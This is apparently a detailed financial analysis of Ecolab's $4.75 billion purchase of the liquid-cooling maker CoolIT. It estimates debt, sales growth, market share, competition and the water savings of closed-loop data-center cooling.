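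The more direct forecast is that CoolIT will add to adjusted EPS in 2028, before amortization, according to AllMind AI, a service that summarizes financial news. Ecolab's own numbers allow a rough check. Interest on the $4.75 billion price, at the notes' average rate, is about $238 million a year. Ecolab's March forecast implies that CoolIT will earn adjusted EBITDA of $198 million in 2027, which is less than the interest. If those earnings grew by 30 percent in 2028, they would reach $257 million, enough to cover the interest and leave $19 million for depreciation.

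The forecast is therefore plausible but has little room for error, unless CoolIT grows faster than Ecolab assumed in March. That may be happening, since CoolIT's sales have more than doubled in 2026. Ecolab could also reduce the interest by repaying some of the debt.

Amortization of 39 cents a share would come to about $140 million a year before tax, so CoolIT would have to earn nearly $380 million to cover both costs. With growth of 30 percent a year from 2027, it would reach that level in 2030. CoolIT could therefore take two years longer than the 2028 forecast suggests to add to the adjusted EPS that Ecolab normally reports.

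### How much debt does Ecolab have now?

In March, Ecolab forecast that its leverage ratio would be about 3 when the deal closed. 24/7 Wall St. reports that the ratio rose in the third quarter but gives no figure. Ecolab's accounts for June 30, two days before it paid for CoolIT, contain enough information to estimate the ratio.

Ecolab had $13.18 billion of debt and $5.14 billion of cash, so its net debt was $8.04 billion. Paying for CoolIT raised that to about $12.79 billion. In the first half of the year Ecolab had adjusted EBITDA of about $2.02 billion. Doubling this and adding CoolIT's expected $164 million gives about $4.2 billion a year:

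$12.79 billion ÷ $4.2 billion ≈ 3.0

This matches Ecolab's forecast. The same calculation without CoolIT gives about 2.0, so meeting Ecolab's target would return leverage to its level before the purchase.

Profit growth will bring leverage down part of the way. If adjusted EBITDA grows by 10 percent a year, it will reach about $5.1 billion by the middle of 2028. At a leverage of 2, Ecolab could then have $10.2 billion of net debt, so it would have to pay off about $2.6 billion in two years.

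Ecolab had far less than that to spare in the first half of 2026. It had $163 million left after investing in plants and equipment and paying dividends, but it spent $669 million buying back shares. Some of the shortfall may be temporary, because unpaid customer invoices, inventories and similar items absorbed about $450 million. Without that outflow, Ecolab would have had about $616 million, nearly enough to keep to the plan. But keeping to the plan would still leave almost nothing for buybacks or another large acquisition.

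The target is loosely worded. If Ecolab counted leverage of 2.3 as "about 2", it would need to pay off only about $1.1 billion. It can reduce its debt by repaying older notes as they mature instead of borrowing again, and $2.75 billion of those notes come due between 2026 and 2028.

The terms of the new notes, as described in Ecolab's Form 8-K, restrict such things as pledging property to other lenders but do not limit total debt, so missing the target would not in itself break them. A cut in Ecolab's credit rating, an agency's judgment of how likely it is to repay, would not by itself force early repayment. Holders can demand early repayment, at 101 percent of principal, only if control of Ecolab changes hands and the notes also fall below investment grade, the level many cautious investors require.

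A lower rating would still make new borrowing more expensive. At $12.8 billion of net debt, each extra percentage point of interest would eventually cost $128 million a year, or about 35 cents a share after tax. The increase would come slowly, because Ecolab's notes have fixed rates and the last ones aren't due until 2055.

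## Why did CoolIT's sales more than double, and what has happened since the takeover?

CoolIT's sales more than doubled mainly because operators were buying many more of the newest AI racks, which need liquid cooling. Ecolab says CoolIT has kept up that pace since the takeover. Ecolab has published CoolIT's growth rates but not its sales, so outsiders have to estimate the dollar amounts. The most widely quoted result since closing, 63 percent growth in Global High-Tech, doesn't include CoolIT. Global High-Tech now has to grow by about 28 percent a year to meet Ecolab's 2030 target. That is possible, but even one year without growth would make it very hard.

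### What Ecolab reported

When Ecolab closed the deal on July 2, it announced that CoolIT's "year-to-date sales have grown more than 100%", presumably compared with the same months of 2025. Ecolab didn't give an end date, but the period can't have run much past June, so all of this growth came while KKR still owned CoolIT.

Ecolab gave no dollar amounts with that figure, and didn't disclose how much each large customer bought or how many orders CoolIT had yet to fill. The number of unfilled orders would be the most useful for judging future sales. Operators usually order cooling equipment well before they need it, so sales in early 2026 partly reflect decisions from 2025, and a drop in orders would take a while to reduce sales.

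The $550 million that Ecolab mentioned in March was a forecast of CoolIT's sales over the following 12 months, roughly April 2026 to March 2027. MarketBeat calls it a "revenue base", which could suggest that CoolIT was already selling that much before its sales doubled. If so, CoolIT would now be selling more than $1.1 billion a year, which Ecolab's third-quarter results rule out.

KKR's projection that CoolIT's revenue would quadruple under its ownership through 2026 points to a more plausible history. If CoolIT sells $550 million in 2026, twice its 2025 sales, it sold about $275 million in 2025 and about $140 million around the time KKR bought it. On those estimates, its sales doubled in about two years, then doubled again in one.

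### Why demand rose so quickly

In March, Ecolab's chief executive, Christophe Beck, told investors that the industry was planning about 50 gigawatts of additional AI computing, according to MarketBeat. He expected this to require about 1,000 new data centers and 70 new chip factories over the next few years. That averages 50 megawatts per data center. If all of that went to liquid-cooled racks, an average site would need at least 25 of CoolIT's 2-megawatt CDUs, so a single project can noticeably increase CoolIT's sales.

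Operators were also moving from racks that fans could cool to racks that fans could not. This multiplied the effect of new construction. Suppose operators add 30 percent more AI capacity than they did the year before, while the liquid-cooled share of that new capacity rises from 50 to 80 percent:

1.30 × (80 ÷ 50) = 2.08

If construction grew by only 30 percent but demand for liquid cooling more than doubled, CoolIT could double its sales without taking any business from competitors. These figures are invented for illustration.

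The doubling is unlikely to last, because the liquid-cooled share can't go above 100 percent. Moving from 80 to 100 percent would raise demand by only a quarter. After that, apart from replacements and the conversion of older halls, the market could grow only as fast as construction.

The 5 percent adoption rate that Beck cites covers data centers of every kind. Liquid cooling's share of new AI capacity must be far higher, because Nvidia's current racks can't run without it, so there may be less room for growth than a 5 percent adoption rate would leave.

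Low adoption also doesn't guarantee that sales will keep growing, because sales depend on how many data centers switch each year. If adoption rose from 5 to 20 percent over three years, by 5 percentage points a year, suppliers would equip about the same number of data centers each year. Adoption would quadruple, but yearly equipment sales would stay flat unless each site bought more.

### How big is the market?

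Beck estimated that the direct-to-chip market was worth $5 billion and growing by about 30 percent a year. He also cited industry estimates that the wider liquid-cooling market could reach about $50 billion by 2035. The second estimate adds little support to the first, because it is close to what the same growth rate would produce: a $5 billion market growing by 30 percent a year for nine years would reach $53 billion in 2035. The $50 billion also includes other kinds of liquid cooling, so direct-to-chip systems would have to grow somewhat more slowly than 30 percent a year to fit within it.

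Dell'Oro's more cautious forecast of $7 billion by 2029 implies growth of only 12 percent a year from Beck's $5 billion. CoolIT's recent sales suggest that the market is currently growing faster than that.

Beck's own construction figures don't show which growth forecast is right. Morgan Stanley's estimates for the liquid-cooling parts inside Nvidia's racks work out to about $370 per kilowatt for a GB300 and $245 for a Vera Rubin. At those prices, 50 gigawatts would need $12 billion to $18 billion of parts inside the racks, plus the CDUs. The market would total about $31 billion over four years if it grew by 30 percent a year, and about $24 billion on Dell'Oro's slower path, and either total could cover the equipment for 50 gigawatts.

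Beck also cited expectations that the world's AI computing power would roughly double in three to four years. That is 19 to 26 percent a year, so the liquid-cooling market can grow by 30 percent only if operators also use liquid cooling for a rising share of new capacity or spend more on it per kilowatt. Morgan Stanley's estimates point to lower spending per kilowatt, at least inside the rack.

### Where CoolIT sells, and how much more it could make

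CoolIT's $550 million in sales split two to one between CDUs and cold plates, or about $367 million and $183 million. According to MarketBeat, North America accounts for about half of sales, Europe for a third and Asia for 20 percent (rounding brings the total slightly above 100 percent). Selling in several regions gives CoolIT some protection against local problems, such as a shortage of grid connections in one country, but less against a general cut in spending, because the American hyperscalers also build in Europe and Asia.

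Beck's claim that CoolIT could double its sales with its existing capacity looks sound for CDUs. CoolIT says it can make 100 CHx2000 units a week, or 5,200 a year. If it had sold that many for $367 million, each would have cost about $70,000, or $35 per kilowatt of cooling. That is less than a tenth of Morgan Stanley's figure for the parts inside a GB300 rack, which is hard to believe for a business that earns twice as much from CDUs as from cold plates, so CoolIT is almost certainly making far fewer than 100 a week. It also has manufacturing partners in Asia.

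Those 5,200 units could cool about 10 gigawatts of computing. The 50 gigawatts Beck described would come to 12.5 to 17 gigawatts a year if spread over three to four years, so CoolIT could in theory supply CDUs for most of it. CDU capacity is therefore unlikely to limit CoolIT's growth soon. The quoted rate does not cover cold plates, which need their own production lines.

Ecolab plans to invest on what Beck called a "pay-as-you-grow" basis, adding capacity in steps as demand appears. This reduces the risk of idle factories.

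### The first quarter under Ecolab

Ecolab's third quarter, from July to September 2026, was the first to include CoolIT. Ecolab's total sales were $4.69 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St., and its organic growth was 7 percent. According to Walen, Beck said CoolIT had more than doubled its sales. 24/7 Wall St. instead says CoolIT should achieve this over its first year with Ecolab, which runs until July 2027, so its version is partly a forecast.

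The results for Global Water, the segment that includes CoolIT, make it possible to estimate the amounts. InTickers gives the segment's sales as $2.48 billion, up about 21 percent in total and 9 percent organically. The gap between those rates comes from acquired businesses and changes in exchange rates:

$2.48 billion ÷ 1.21 ≈ $2.05 billion a year earlier

$2.05 billion × (21% − 9%) ≈ $246 million

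Nearly all of the $246 million should come from CoolIT and Ovivo, the ultrapure-water business. Exchange rates could have raised or lowered the figure by perhaps $20 million to $40 million, judging by the gaps of one or two percentage points in Ecolab's pest-control and life-sciences businesses.

CoolIT's March forecast of $550 million a year comes to about $138 million a quarter. That would leave about $108 million for Ovivo, which is reasonable for a business bought for about $1.8 billion. Sales of $1.1 billion a year would put CoolIT at $275 million a quarter, more than the two businesses probably sold together. CoolIT's sales have therefore doubled to roughly $550 million a year, rather than from $550 million to $1.1 billion.

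CoolIT may still be ahead of the forecast. If Ovivo sold only $80 million in the quarter, for example, CoolIT would have sold about $166 million, an annual rate of more than $660 million.

Beck also said that Ecolab's sales would have grown at a high-single-digit rate if CoolIT and Ovivo had been part of the company in both years. This fits the estimates above. If CoolIT's quarterly sales rose from about $70 million to $140 million, and Ovivo's grew by about 15 percent, Ecolab's growth would have been a little under 9 percent.

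### Why the 63 percent growth doesn't include CoolIT

Global High-Tech grew 63 percent organically in the third quarter, up from the 29 percent Ecolab reported for the second. According to 24/7 Wall St., Beck credited the purchases of CoolIT and Ovivo. But Ecolab's definition of organic growth excludes an acquired business for its first 12 months. Ecolab had owned CoolIT for three months and Ovivo for less than ten, so neither company's own sales could have contributed to the figure.

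The 63 percent increase cannot include the acquisitions' $246 million. If it did, Global High-Tech's sales in the same quarter of 2025 would have been at least $390 million, or almost $1.6 billion a year. But in July 2026, Ecolab put the whole business at just under $1.5 billion a year with both acquisitions included.

The growth must therefore have come from products and services Ecolab already sold. Walen attributes it to data-center cooling and systems that help chip factories reuse water. The mix-up probably arose because Beck discussed the acquisitions alongside the 63 percent figure. CoolIT might have helped a little indirectly, since any coolant Ecolab sold to a CoolIT customer would count as organic growth. But the two had been one company for only three months, and they did not launch their combined cooling platform until November, as Climate Control News reported.

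The 63 percent growth is quite small in dollars. Global High-Tech's sales of $1.5 billion a year come to about $375 million a quarter. Subtracting the acquisitions leaves about $129 million for the older business, up from about $79 million a year earlier. That increase of roughly $50 million would account for a little over one percentage point of Ecolab's 7 percent organic growth.

The jump from 29 to 63 percent growth amounts to only about $27 million in sales on the same base, and one or two large projects could have accounted for it. Beck cautioned investors that 63 percent was not a steady rate and that quarterly results could vary.

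Ovivo begins to count toward organic growth in mid-December 2026, and CoolIT in July 2027. Ecolab will then compare CoolIT's sales with those of late 2026, after they had already doubled, so the doubling will never appear in Ecolab's organic growth.

### Can Global High-Tech reach $4 billion by 2030?

Ecolab's target for Global High-Tech is $4 billion in sales with a 25 percent operating margin. That would give the business an operating profit of $1 billion a year, nearly a third of what the whole company would earn in a year at its second-quarter pace. Sales would have to grow about 28 percent a year to rise from $1.5 billion to $4 billion in four years. Ecolab describes its goal as growth of more than 25 percent a year, but growth of exactly 25 percent would bring sales to only $3.66 billion.

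How much CoolIT needs to grow depends on the rest of Global High-Tech. If CoolIT accounts for $550 million of sales in 2026, the other businesses account for about $950 million.

| Yearly growth of the other businesses | Their sales in 2030 | Sales CoolIT would need in 2030 | Yearly growth CoolIT would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $1.66 billion | $2.34 billion | 44% |
| 20% | $1.97 billion | $2.03 billion | 39% |
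| 25% | $2.32 billion | $1.68 billion | 32% |
| 30% | $2.71 billion | $1.29 billion | 24% |

Ovivo makes up a large part of those other businesses, and Ecolab expected it to grow at a mid-teens rate in 2026. The older Ecolab business has been growing much faster. If the two together grow 25 percent a year, CoolIT has to grow 32 percent, slightly more than management's estimate for the market.

A strong 2027 would make the target much easier to reach. If CoolIT doubled its sales again, to $1.1 billion, and the other businesses grew by 25 percent, Global High-Tech would reach about $2.3 billion. It would then need to grow by only about 20 percent a year until 2030. But if it grew by 28 percent in 2027 and not at all in 2028, it would need to grow by about 44 percent in both 2029 and 2030.

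Meeting the 25 percent growth target would add about $375 million to Global High-Tech's sales in a year, or 2 percent of Ecolab's current annual sales of nearly $19 billion. Ecolab aims for total organic growth of 5 to 7 percent, so it is counting on Global High-Tech, which is about 8 percent of its business, for roughly a third of that growth.

### What could slow it down?

The biggest danger to CoolIT is a cut in AI spending, but its growth could stop even if spending only levelled off. Suppose operators add 10 gigawatts of AI capacity in one year, then 13 gigawatts in each of the next two. Total capacity still grows in the third year, but demand for new cooling equipment is flat. If operators then go back to adding 10 gigawatts, demand falls by 23 percent.

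24/7 Wall St. likewise concludes that Ecolab's expected acceleration in 2027 depends on AI data centers continuing to buy at the third quarter's pace. If that buying slowed, the rest of Global High-Tech would offer limited protection, because it sells to chip factories and other parts of data centers, and many of those factories are expanding to supply the same AI boom.

CoolIT also relies on a small group of customers. Hyperscalers provide about 60 percent of its revenue, according to Fortune, which would be $330 million out of $550 million. If four of them bought equal amounts, each would account for 15 percent of CoolIT's sales. In a year when sales would otherwise grow 30 percent, losing one would cut growth to about 10 percent. The actual shares are not public, and the largest customer may well account for more than 15 percent.

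Even loyal customers don't buy at a steady rate. If a construction delay pushed a $30 million order from September into October, CoolIT's third-quarter sales would drop by more than a fifth from their estimated $138 million. CoolIT would still get the money, but investors could mistake the delay for a fall in demand, or an early delivery for a surge.

Management has an answer to each of these worries, though some are better than others. Beck acknowledged that orders are uneven when he warned about the 63 percent growth rate. Adding capacity in steps limits the cost of a slowdown. He also argues that new chips require new cold plates, which would give CoolIT some business even when construction is weak, but cold plates provide only a third of its revenue. Low adoption is a reason to expect demand over a decade, but it would help little if hyperscalers paused construction for two years. A pause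 that long before 2030 would probably make the $4 billion unattainable.

Ecolab could withstand such a pause, since halving CoolIT's $550 million in sales would reduce Ecolab's total sales by about 1.5 percent. InTickers expects Ecolab's next results around February 8, 2027, although Ecolab has not confirmed the date. By then, CoolIT's orders for the rest of 2027 will be the more useful figure, if Ecolab publishes them.

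## Who competes with CoolIT, and how secure is its position?

CoolIT is one of the established makers of direct-to-chip equipment, but its main competitors are much larger, and it probably has about a tenth of the market. Its position looks fairly safe for the next year or two, because demand has exceeded supply and operators don't readily replace a cooling supplier they have tested. After that, the most likely problem is lower prices, as hyperscalers write their own designs and more companies learn to build them. Ecolab also wants to sell coolant and service to data centers that use other companies' equipment, which may be harder now that it owns CoolIT.

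### The main rivals

Vertiv, based in Ohio, sells most kinds of equipment used between a data center's grid connection and its servers, including backup power, CDUs and outdoor cooling. Dell'Oro Group ranks it first in liquid cooling and says CoolIT, nVent and Boyd also have strong shares. Vertiv (2026) reported third-quarter sales of $4.3 billion, up 61 percent from a year earlier, and said organic orders had more than doubled. CoolIT's sales in the same quarter were probably around $138 million, about a thirtieth of Vertiv's. Vertiv's total includes power equipment, so it doesn't show how fast the company's liquid-cooling business is growing.

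Vertiv's size helps it because an operator that already buys backup power from the company can add CDUs to the same order. Ecolab is trying to offer something similar through its partnership with Siemens. Vertiv is also moving into CoolIT's specialty. It bought Strategic Thermal Labs, which designs cold plates, and promised that its equipment would still work with any maker's chips and servers, according to Industrial News' *Vertiv adds liquid-cooling expertise with STL*.

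Eaton and Schneider Electric also sell power equipment, and both entered direct-to-chip cooling by buying a specialist. Eaton bought Boyd Thermal, and Schneider bought Motivair. Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment, has invested in the cooling company Accelsius, according to Converge Digest.

nVent, which makes cooling and electrical equipment, is closer to CoolIT in what it sells but is growing from a larger base. It expects data center sales of more than $2 billion in 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *nVent Electric (NVT) Q3 2026* (2026). Its chief executive, Beth Wozniak, credited new products with roughly 30 percentage points of the company's third-quarter growth, so CoolIT is not the only supplier that can turn a new machine into sales quickly.

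| Supplier | Sales | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | about $14.65 billion, forecast for 2026 | The whole company |
| nVent | more than $2 billion, forecast for 2026 | All data center products |
| Boyd Thermal | $1.5 billion, forecast for 2026 | Liquid cooling |
| CoolIT | $550 million, forecast for the 12 months from March 2026 | The whole company |
| Motivair | roughly $190–280 million in 2025, implied by its price | The whole company |

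Asian makers are harder to measure. GII's *全球資料中心液冷市場*, a catalog entry for a market study, lists Delta, Wiwynn, Kaori and Daikin among the companies profiled but gives no sales for them. Wiwynn builds servers for hyperscalers, and Supermicro, also on the list, sells servers with its own liquid cooling. Server makers like these can both buy CoolIT's cold plates and compete with it.

Dell'Oro also singles out Aaon, an American maker of air-conditioning equipment, which gained share rapidly by customizing products for hyperscalers. CoolIT sells to hyperscalers in much the same way. Aaon's rise shows that a company can win hyperscalers' orders without CoolIT's 25 years of experience with liquid cooling.

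### What share of the market does CoolIT have?

Public estimates of market share differ too much to be of much use. The Business Research Company says Vertiv led the market in 2024 with 3 percent, while Global Market Insights says it led in 2025 with 11.3 percent. Both are commercial research firms, and they probably count different products.

Global Market Insights does not list CoolIT among the top five companies, which together hold 35 percent of the market. The four other than Vertiv average 5.9 percent each, so CoolIT's share would have to be below that. If CoolIT sold about $275 million in 2025, the market would then have been worth at least $4.6 billion. But according to Converge Digest, Dell'Oro had direct liquid cooling on pace to exceed $2 billion that year, and a market of that size would give CoolIT a share of up to 14 percent.

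MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market* estimates the 2026 market for all kinds of liquid cooling at $4.07 billion. CoolIT's $550 million would again be about 14 percent of the total. If both market estimates are right, the market doubled between 2025 and 2026, and CoolIT doubled its sales without gaining share.

But $4.07 billion looks too low. Boyd alone expects $1.5 billion from liquid cooling. If Vertiv is the market leader, it should be selling at least as much:

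$1.5 billion + $1.5 billion + $0.55 billion = $3.55 billion

That would leave about $500 million for nVent, Motivair, Aaon and every Asian maker. Even the $5 billion market that Christophe Beck described in March would leave them only $1.45 billion. So CoolIT's share may be somewhat below the 11 percent that Beck's figure implies.

### How a supplier wins an order

The chip developer sets limits for the coolant's temperature, flow, pressure and cleanliness, and usually publishes a reference design that meets them. The server maker then tests cold plates and manifolds in its own machines and keeps a list of approved parts. The data center's operator, or an engineering firm working for it, usually chooses the CDUs and may try a few in one hall before placing a large order.

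CoolIT has an early advantage because it designs custom cooling for Nvidia and AMD. A cold plate has to be ready when the chip is, so its designer needs the chip's dimensions and heat map long before they are public. A supplier that misses one generation may have to wait a year or more for the next.

Nvidia's approval lets CoolIT compete for orders but doesn't guarantee any. Nvidia has good reason to approve several makers, since a shortage of cooling parts could delay racks that sell for millions of dollars. Nvidia could also buy the cold plates itself and supply server makers with finished trays. CoolIT would then depend on one buyer for much of its cold-plate business, which brings in a third of its revenue.

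Once a supplier's equipment is working, a lower price is rarely reason enough to replace it. Morgan Stanley estimates that the liquid-cooling parts inside a Vera Rubin rack cost about $55,710, so a rival charging 10 percent less would save the operator about $5,600. At an illustrative $3 an hour per GPU, renting out the rack's 72 GPUs brings in about $5,200 a day, so a fault that stopped the rack for little more than a day would wipe out the saving. Operators also train technicians on one system, stock its spare parts and connect its controls to their own software.

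The same fear of stoppages leads large buyers to add a second supplier. A second supplier protects them if a factory closes or a batch of parts is faulty, and gives them a competing price to quote in negotiations. The original supplier's installed equipment usually stays in place, but it gets a smaller share of new orders. If a hyperscaler that accounts for 15 percent of CoolIT's sales gave half its orders to another supplier, CoolIT would lose about $41 million in annual sales.

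CDUs are easier to buy from several suppliers than cold plates are. An operator can install CoolIT's CDUs in one hall and Vertiv's in the next, provided both meet the rack's limits, whereas the server maker has to repeat its tests for a different cold plate.

### Customers that design their own equipment

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all designed cooling equipment for their own data centers. Google has shared the most of its work, publishing its CDU design, Project Deschutes, through the Open Compute Project so that other manufacturers can build it and other operators can order it. When a buyer can get quotes from several companies for the same CDU, CoolIT's engineering matters less than its factory costs and delivery times.

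Amazon said in July 2025 that it had developed its own cooling unit for Nvidia's Blackwell racks, the In-Row Heat Exchanger, because the products on sale would have taken up too much floor space or used too much water. The unit pumps coolant through cold plates, and fans blow the heat into the room's air. CoolIT's AHx240 does the same job. Microsoft also designed a liquid cooler, which stands beside the racks of its Maia chips.

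Hyperscalers that design their own equipment still need someone to make it, so CoolIT won't necessarily lose the sale. It could build Google's CDU, for example. But it might earn less on each unit it builds to a customer's design. Hyperscalers provide about $330 million of CoolIT's $550 million in sales. If they buy CDUs and cold plates in the same proportions as CoolIT's other customers, about $220 million of that is CDUs. If CoolIT kept all of these CDU orders but earned a 15 percent margin on them instead of 30 percent, its adjusted EBITDA would fall by $33 million, or a fifth.

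Losing the orders would be worse. If hyperscalers moved half of their CDU orders to other manufacturers in a year when CoolIT's sales would otherwise have grown 30 percent, its sales would grow only 4 percent.

Hyperscalers also have a reason to keep buying finished products. A new Nvidia rack can require more flow or pressure than last year's, and a hyperscaler with its own CDU has to pay engineers to update it. A supplier can spread that cost over many customers. Colocation operators, whose tenants bring different racks, are less likely to design their own CDUs, but they could buy one built to Google's design if it became cheap enough.

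### Will prices fall?

They don't seem to have fallen much so far. At the end of 2025, suppliers' backlogs were growing in power, cooling and distribution at the same time, according to Dell'Oro's research director, Alex Cordovil, in tEDmag's *Data Center Physical Infrastructure Market Up 20% Y/Y*. Vertiv alone had a backlog of $15 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Vertiv’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2026), roughly as much as the company expects to sell in all of 2026. Buyers have little bargaining power when backlogs are that long.

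Vertiv's profit margin supports this. Its adjusted operating margin rose 2.9 percentage points to 25.2 percent in the third quarter, according to 张 in *AI液冷龙头Vertiv Q3营收同比增长61%，订单增速超100%，盘前暴涨超15%*. The company credited larger volumes and more efficient manufacturing. A price war would normally have lowered the margin, although profits from Vertiv's power equipment could be hiding some pressure on its cooling products.

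Standard designs could change this once factories catch up with demand. Global Market Insights' *Data Center Liquid Cooling Market* forecasts that shared guidelines for coolants, pipes and leak detection will reduce custom engineering and lower project costs. Standardization would help CoolIT by bringing in cautious customers, but it would also make competing products easier to compare.

CoolIT's profit is sensitive to price. It has $550 million of sales and $164 million of adjusted EBITDA, which implies costs of about $386 million. If it cut all its prices by 10 percent and sold the same amount of equipment at the same cost, sales would fall to $495 million and adjusted EBITDA would fall by about a third, to $109 million. CoolIT could offset some of that drop by making its equipment more cheaply as its volumes grow and robots do more of the assembly.

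CoolIT's patents offer only modest protection against cheaper copies. The company has patented a split-flow cold plate, in which liquid enters at the middle of the channels and leaves at both ends. Each half of a channel carries half the liquid over half the distance, so in smooth flow the pressure drop falls to about a quarter. But competitors can reduce the pressure drop with their own channel layouts. CoolIT's long legal dispute with the Danish company Asetek concerned desktop coolers with the pump built onto the cold plate, so it had little bearing on CoolIT's data center products.

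### What if the technology changes?

Immersion cooling is not an immediate threat. Dell'Oro expects operators to adopt it only where its performance or operating benefits justify the trade-offs. Cold plates in which the fluid boils are a more plausible successor, because they fit into ordinary racks. Accelsius, the company Legrand invested in, makes systems that use them.

Microsoft is developing a cooling method that could replace cold plates. In September 2025 it reported laboratory tests of coolant channels etched directly into the back of the chip, which removed heat up to three times better than cold plates, depending on the workload. If chip makers adopted the method, CoolIT could lose most of the $183 million a year it earns from cold plates. The coolant would still need pumps, filters and a heat exchanger, so there would still be demand for CDUs. Mass production is a long way off,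 because chip makers would have to etch the channels without weakening the silicon and keep them from leaking for years.

Dave Cote, Vertiv's executive chairman, argues like Beck that rapid change helps his company, according to 张. Both may be right about the size of the market, but rapid change also gives customers more chances to switch suppliers. Vertiv had $6.2 billion in cash and available credit at the end of September, so it can afford to develop several technologies at once or buy a company that has the right one. CoolIT now has Ecolab's backing, but Ecolab plans to spend the next two years paying down debt.

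### Owning the equipment maker, or working with one

Ecolab, Vertiv and Schneider Electric all want to sell cooling equipment together with maintenance of the coolant inside it. Ecolab added equipment to its existing coolant chemistry business by buying CoolIT. Vertiv, which already had the equipment, bought companies that clean and fill coolant loops and found partners for the chemistry.

Vertiv's largest purchase of this kind was PurgeRite, which flushes new pipes, removes trapped air and filters the liquid. Vertiv agreed to buy it for about $1.0 billion in November 2025 and has since completed the purchase. On September 24, 2026, Vertiv announced an agreement to buy King Environmental Services (Vertiv, 2026). Kitson reports that King does similar work in Europe and also tests new cooling systems under load.

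In June, Solenis, a water-treatment company that competes with Ecolab, became an approved service provider for Dow's coolants. It monitors the fluid's chemistry and works to prevent corrosion, deposits and microbial growth. In November, Vertiv brought Dow and Solenis together in one program. IN4.pl, a Polish technology site, reported on November 5 that the three companies would help customers choose compatible materials, fill and flush their systems, detect leaks and manage the chemistry of both the coolant loop and the facility water loop. Vertiv's software monitors the whole system. Solenis announced its part on November 19 and stressed that customers would keep their freedom of choice.

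Schneider Electric followed on December 1 with a partnership with Veolia, a French water and waste company. They plan to develop joint services and try them at customers' sites before a wider launch in 2027.

| | Ecolab | Vertiv | Schneider Electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | CoolIT, which it owns | Its own | Its own, including Motivair's |
| Coolant | Its own | Dow's | Not announced |
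| Coolant chemistry and testing | Its own staff | Solenis and Dow | Veolia |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Combined platform launched; deliveries due in early 2027 | Program launched in November | Pilots planned |

Ecolab's ownership of CoolIT makes responsibility for failures clearer. If cold plates clog under Vertiv's program, the contracts between Vertiv, Dow and Solenis have to determine who pays. But Ecolab would be investigating its own work if CoolIT's cold plates clogged, so a careful operator might still pay an independent laboratory to find the cause.

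Ecolab also keeps the profit from both equipment and service, and its chemists can work with CoolIT's engineers before a product is finished. Partners can share designs too, but they have to agree on who owns the result and may hold back anything useful to a competitor.

The strongest argument for a partnership is its lower cost. Vertiv gets Solenis's chemistry without buying a chemical company, and it can look for another partner if the arrangement doesn't work out. Combining equipment with fluid care probably has real benefits, but Ecolab could have had many of them for much less than $4.75 billion by signing a similar agreement with CoolIT, or with several equipment makers at once. The purchase therefore makes sense mainly if CoolIT itself grows fast enough to justify the price.

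### Can Ecolab still sell to its rivals' customers?

If CoolIT has about a tenth of the market, its competitors' equipment cools about nine times as much computing as its own does. Ecolab's coolant and monitoring business will be much smaller if it can't sell to the sites that use competitors' equipment.

Global Market Insights attributes about 71 percent of the liquid-cooling market to equipment and 29 percent to services, or about 41 cents of services for each dollar of equipment. If CoolIT's sales grow by 30 percent a year, they will reach $1.57 billion in 2030, and at that ratio the matching services would be worth roughly $640 million. Ecolab would then need around $460 million of additional sales to earn an 8 percent return on the purchase. If those sales came only from servicing CoolIT's equipment, Ecolab would have to win more than 70 percent of that work, some of which CoolIT already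 does. Selling to users of other equipment would make the target far easier to reach.

Operators usually choose their own coolant and water treatment, so Vertiv can't simply exclude Ecolab. An operator with Vertiv's CDUs can hire Ecolab as long as the coolant meets the equipment's specifications and the warranty allows it. Ecolab's older work on cooling towers and facility water is even safer, because it depends little on who made the CDU. An operator with several brands of equipment may also prefer one water company for the whole site.

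Equipment makers can still influence the decision because they recommend coolants, set warranty conditions and decide how much data their machines share with other companies' software. Vertiv has little reason to give Ecolab detailed readings from its CDUs when Ecolab could use them to improve CoolIT's. Vertiv can also include Solenis's service in its own quote, so Ecolab would have to persuade the customer to replace a service already in the package.

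Vertiv and Schneider both announced their partnerships within five months of Ecolab completing the purchase. They may have planned the partnerships anyway, since their customers needed fluid care whoever owned CoolIT. But two large equipment makers that might have worked with Ecolab are now promoting its competitors. Solenis can also offer its services to CoolIT's customers, because it doesn't need to own a CDU maker to look after the liquid in a CDU.

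## Does liquid cooling cut the water and energy that data centers use?

Liquid cooling usually saves energy. It saves water only if the data center also stops evaporating water outdoors, which depends more on the outdoor equipment and the local climate than on CoolIT's products. Nvidia's newest racks accept coolant warm enough to make that practical in much of the world, so Ecolab's "near-zero water footprint" is achievable at the site. It is much harder to achieve if the footprint includes water used by power plants and chip factories. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and companies' own figures.

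### Where the water goes

When it closed the CoolIT deal, Ecolab said closed-loop systems could move data centers toward that near-zero footprint. Later in July, its chief executive, Christophe Beck, argued that CoolIT's closed loops capture heat without misting or evaporating water, according to The News International's *Ecolab bets $7bn to tackle AI's growing water problem* (2026). He is right about the coolant loop, but air-cooled data centers commonly have a closed facility water loop too, and many still use a lot of water.

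Filling a closed loop takes little water. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026), a review of 31 earlier studies, estimates that the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data center holds roughly 0.5 million to 1.5 million liters. That is what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

The heat still has to leave the building, often through a cooling tower, which sprays warm water through moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest becomes cooler. Evaporating a liter of water at about 30°C takes roughly 2,430 kilojoules, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 3,600 kilojoules:

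3,600 ÷ 2,430 ≈ 1.5 liters per kWh of heat

If all its heat were removed by evaporation, a 120 kW rack would evaporate about 180 liters of water an hour. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center would evaporate about 3.6 million liters a day. In about ten hours, it would evaporate as much water as Masanet's higher estimate for filling the loop.

Real towers can use less or more than this. In cool weather, the air carries off part of the heat without evaporation. But evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some water and replace it. If they drain it when the minerals are four times as concentrated as in the supply, the tower needs 2.0 liters for every 1.5 that evaporate. At eight times the supply's concentration, it needs 1.7 liters.

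Ecolab sells the water treatment that lets operators wait longer before draining water from a cooling tower, without scale or corrosion. It therefore earns money from evaporative towers as well as sealed loops. In this example, better treatment saves 14 percent of the tower's water, while a dry cooler would save all of it. A customer who switched to dry coolers would also buy less treatment from Ecolab.

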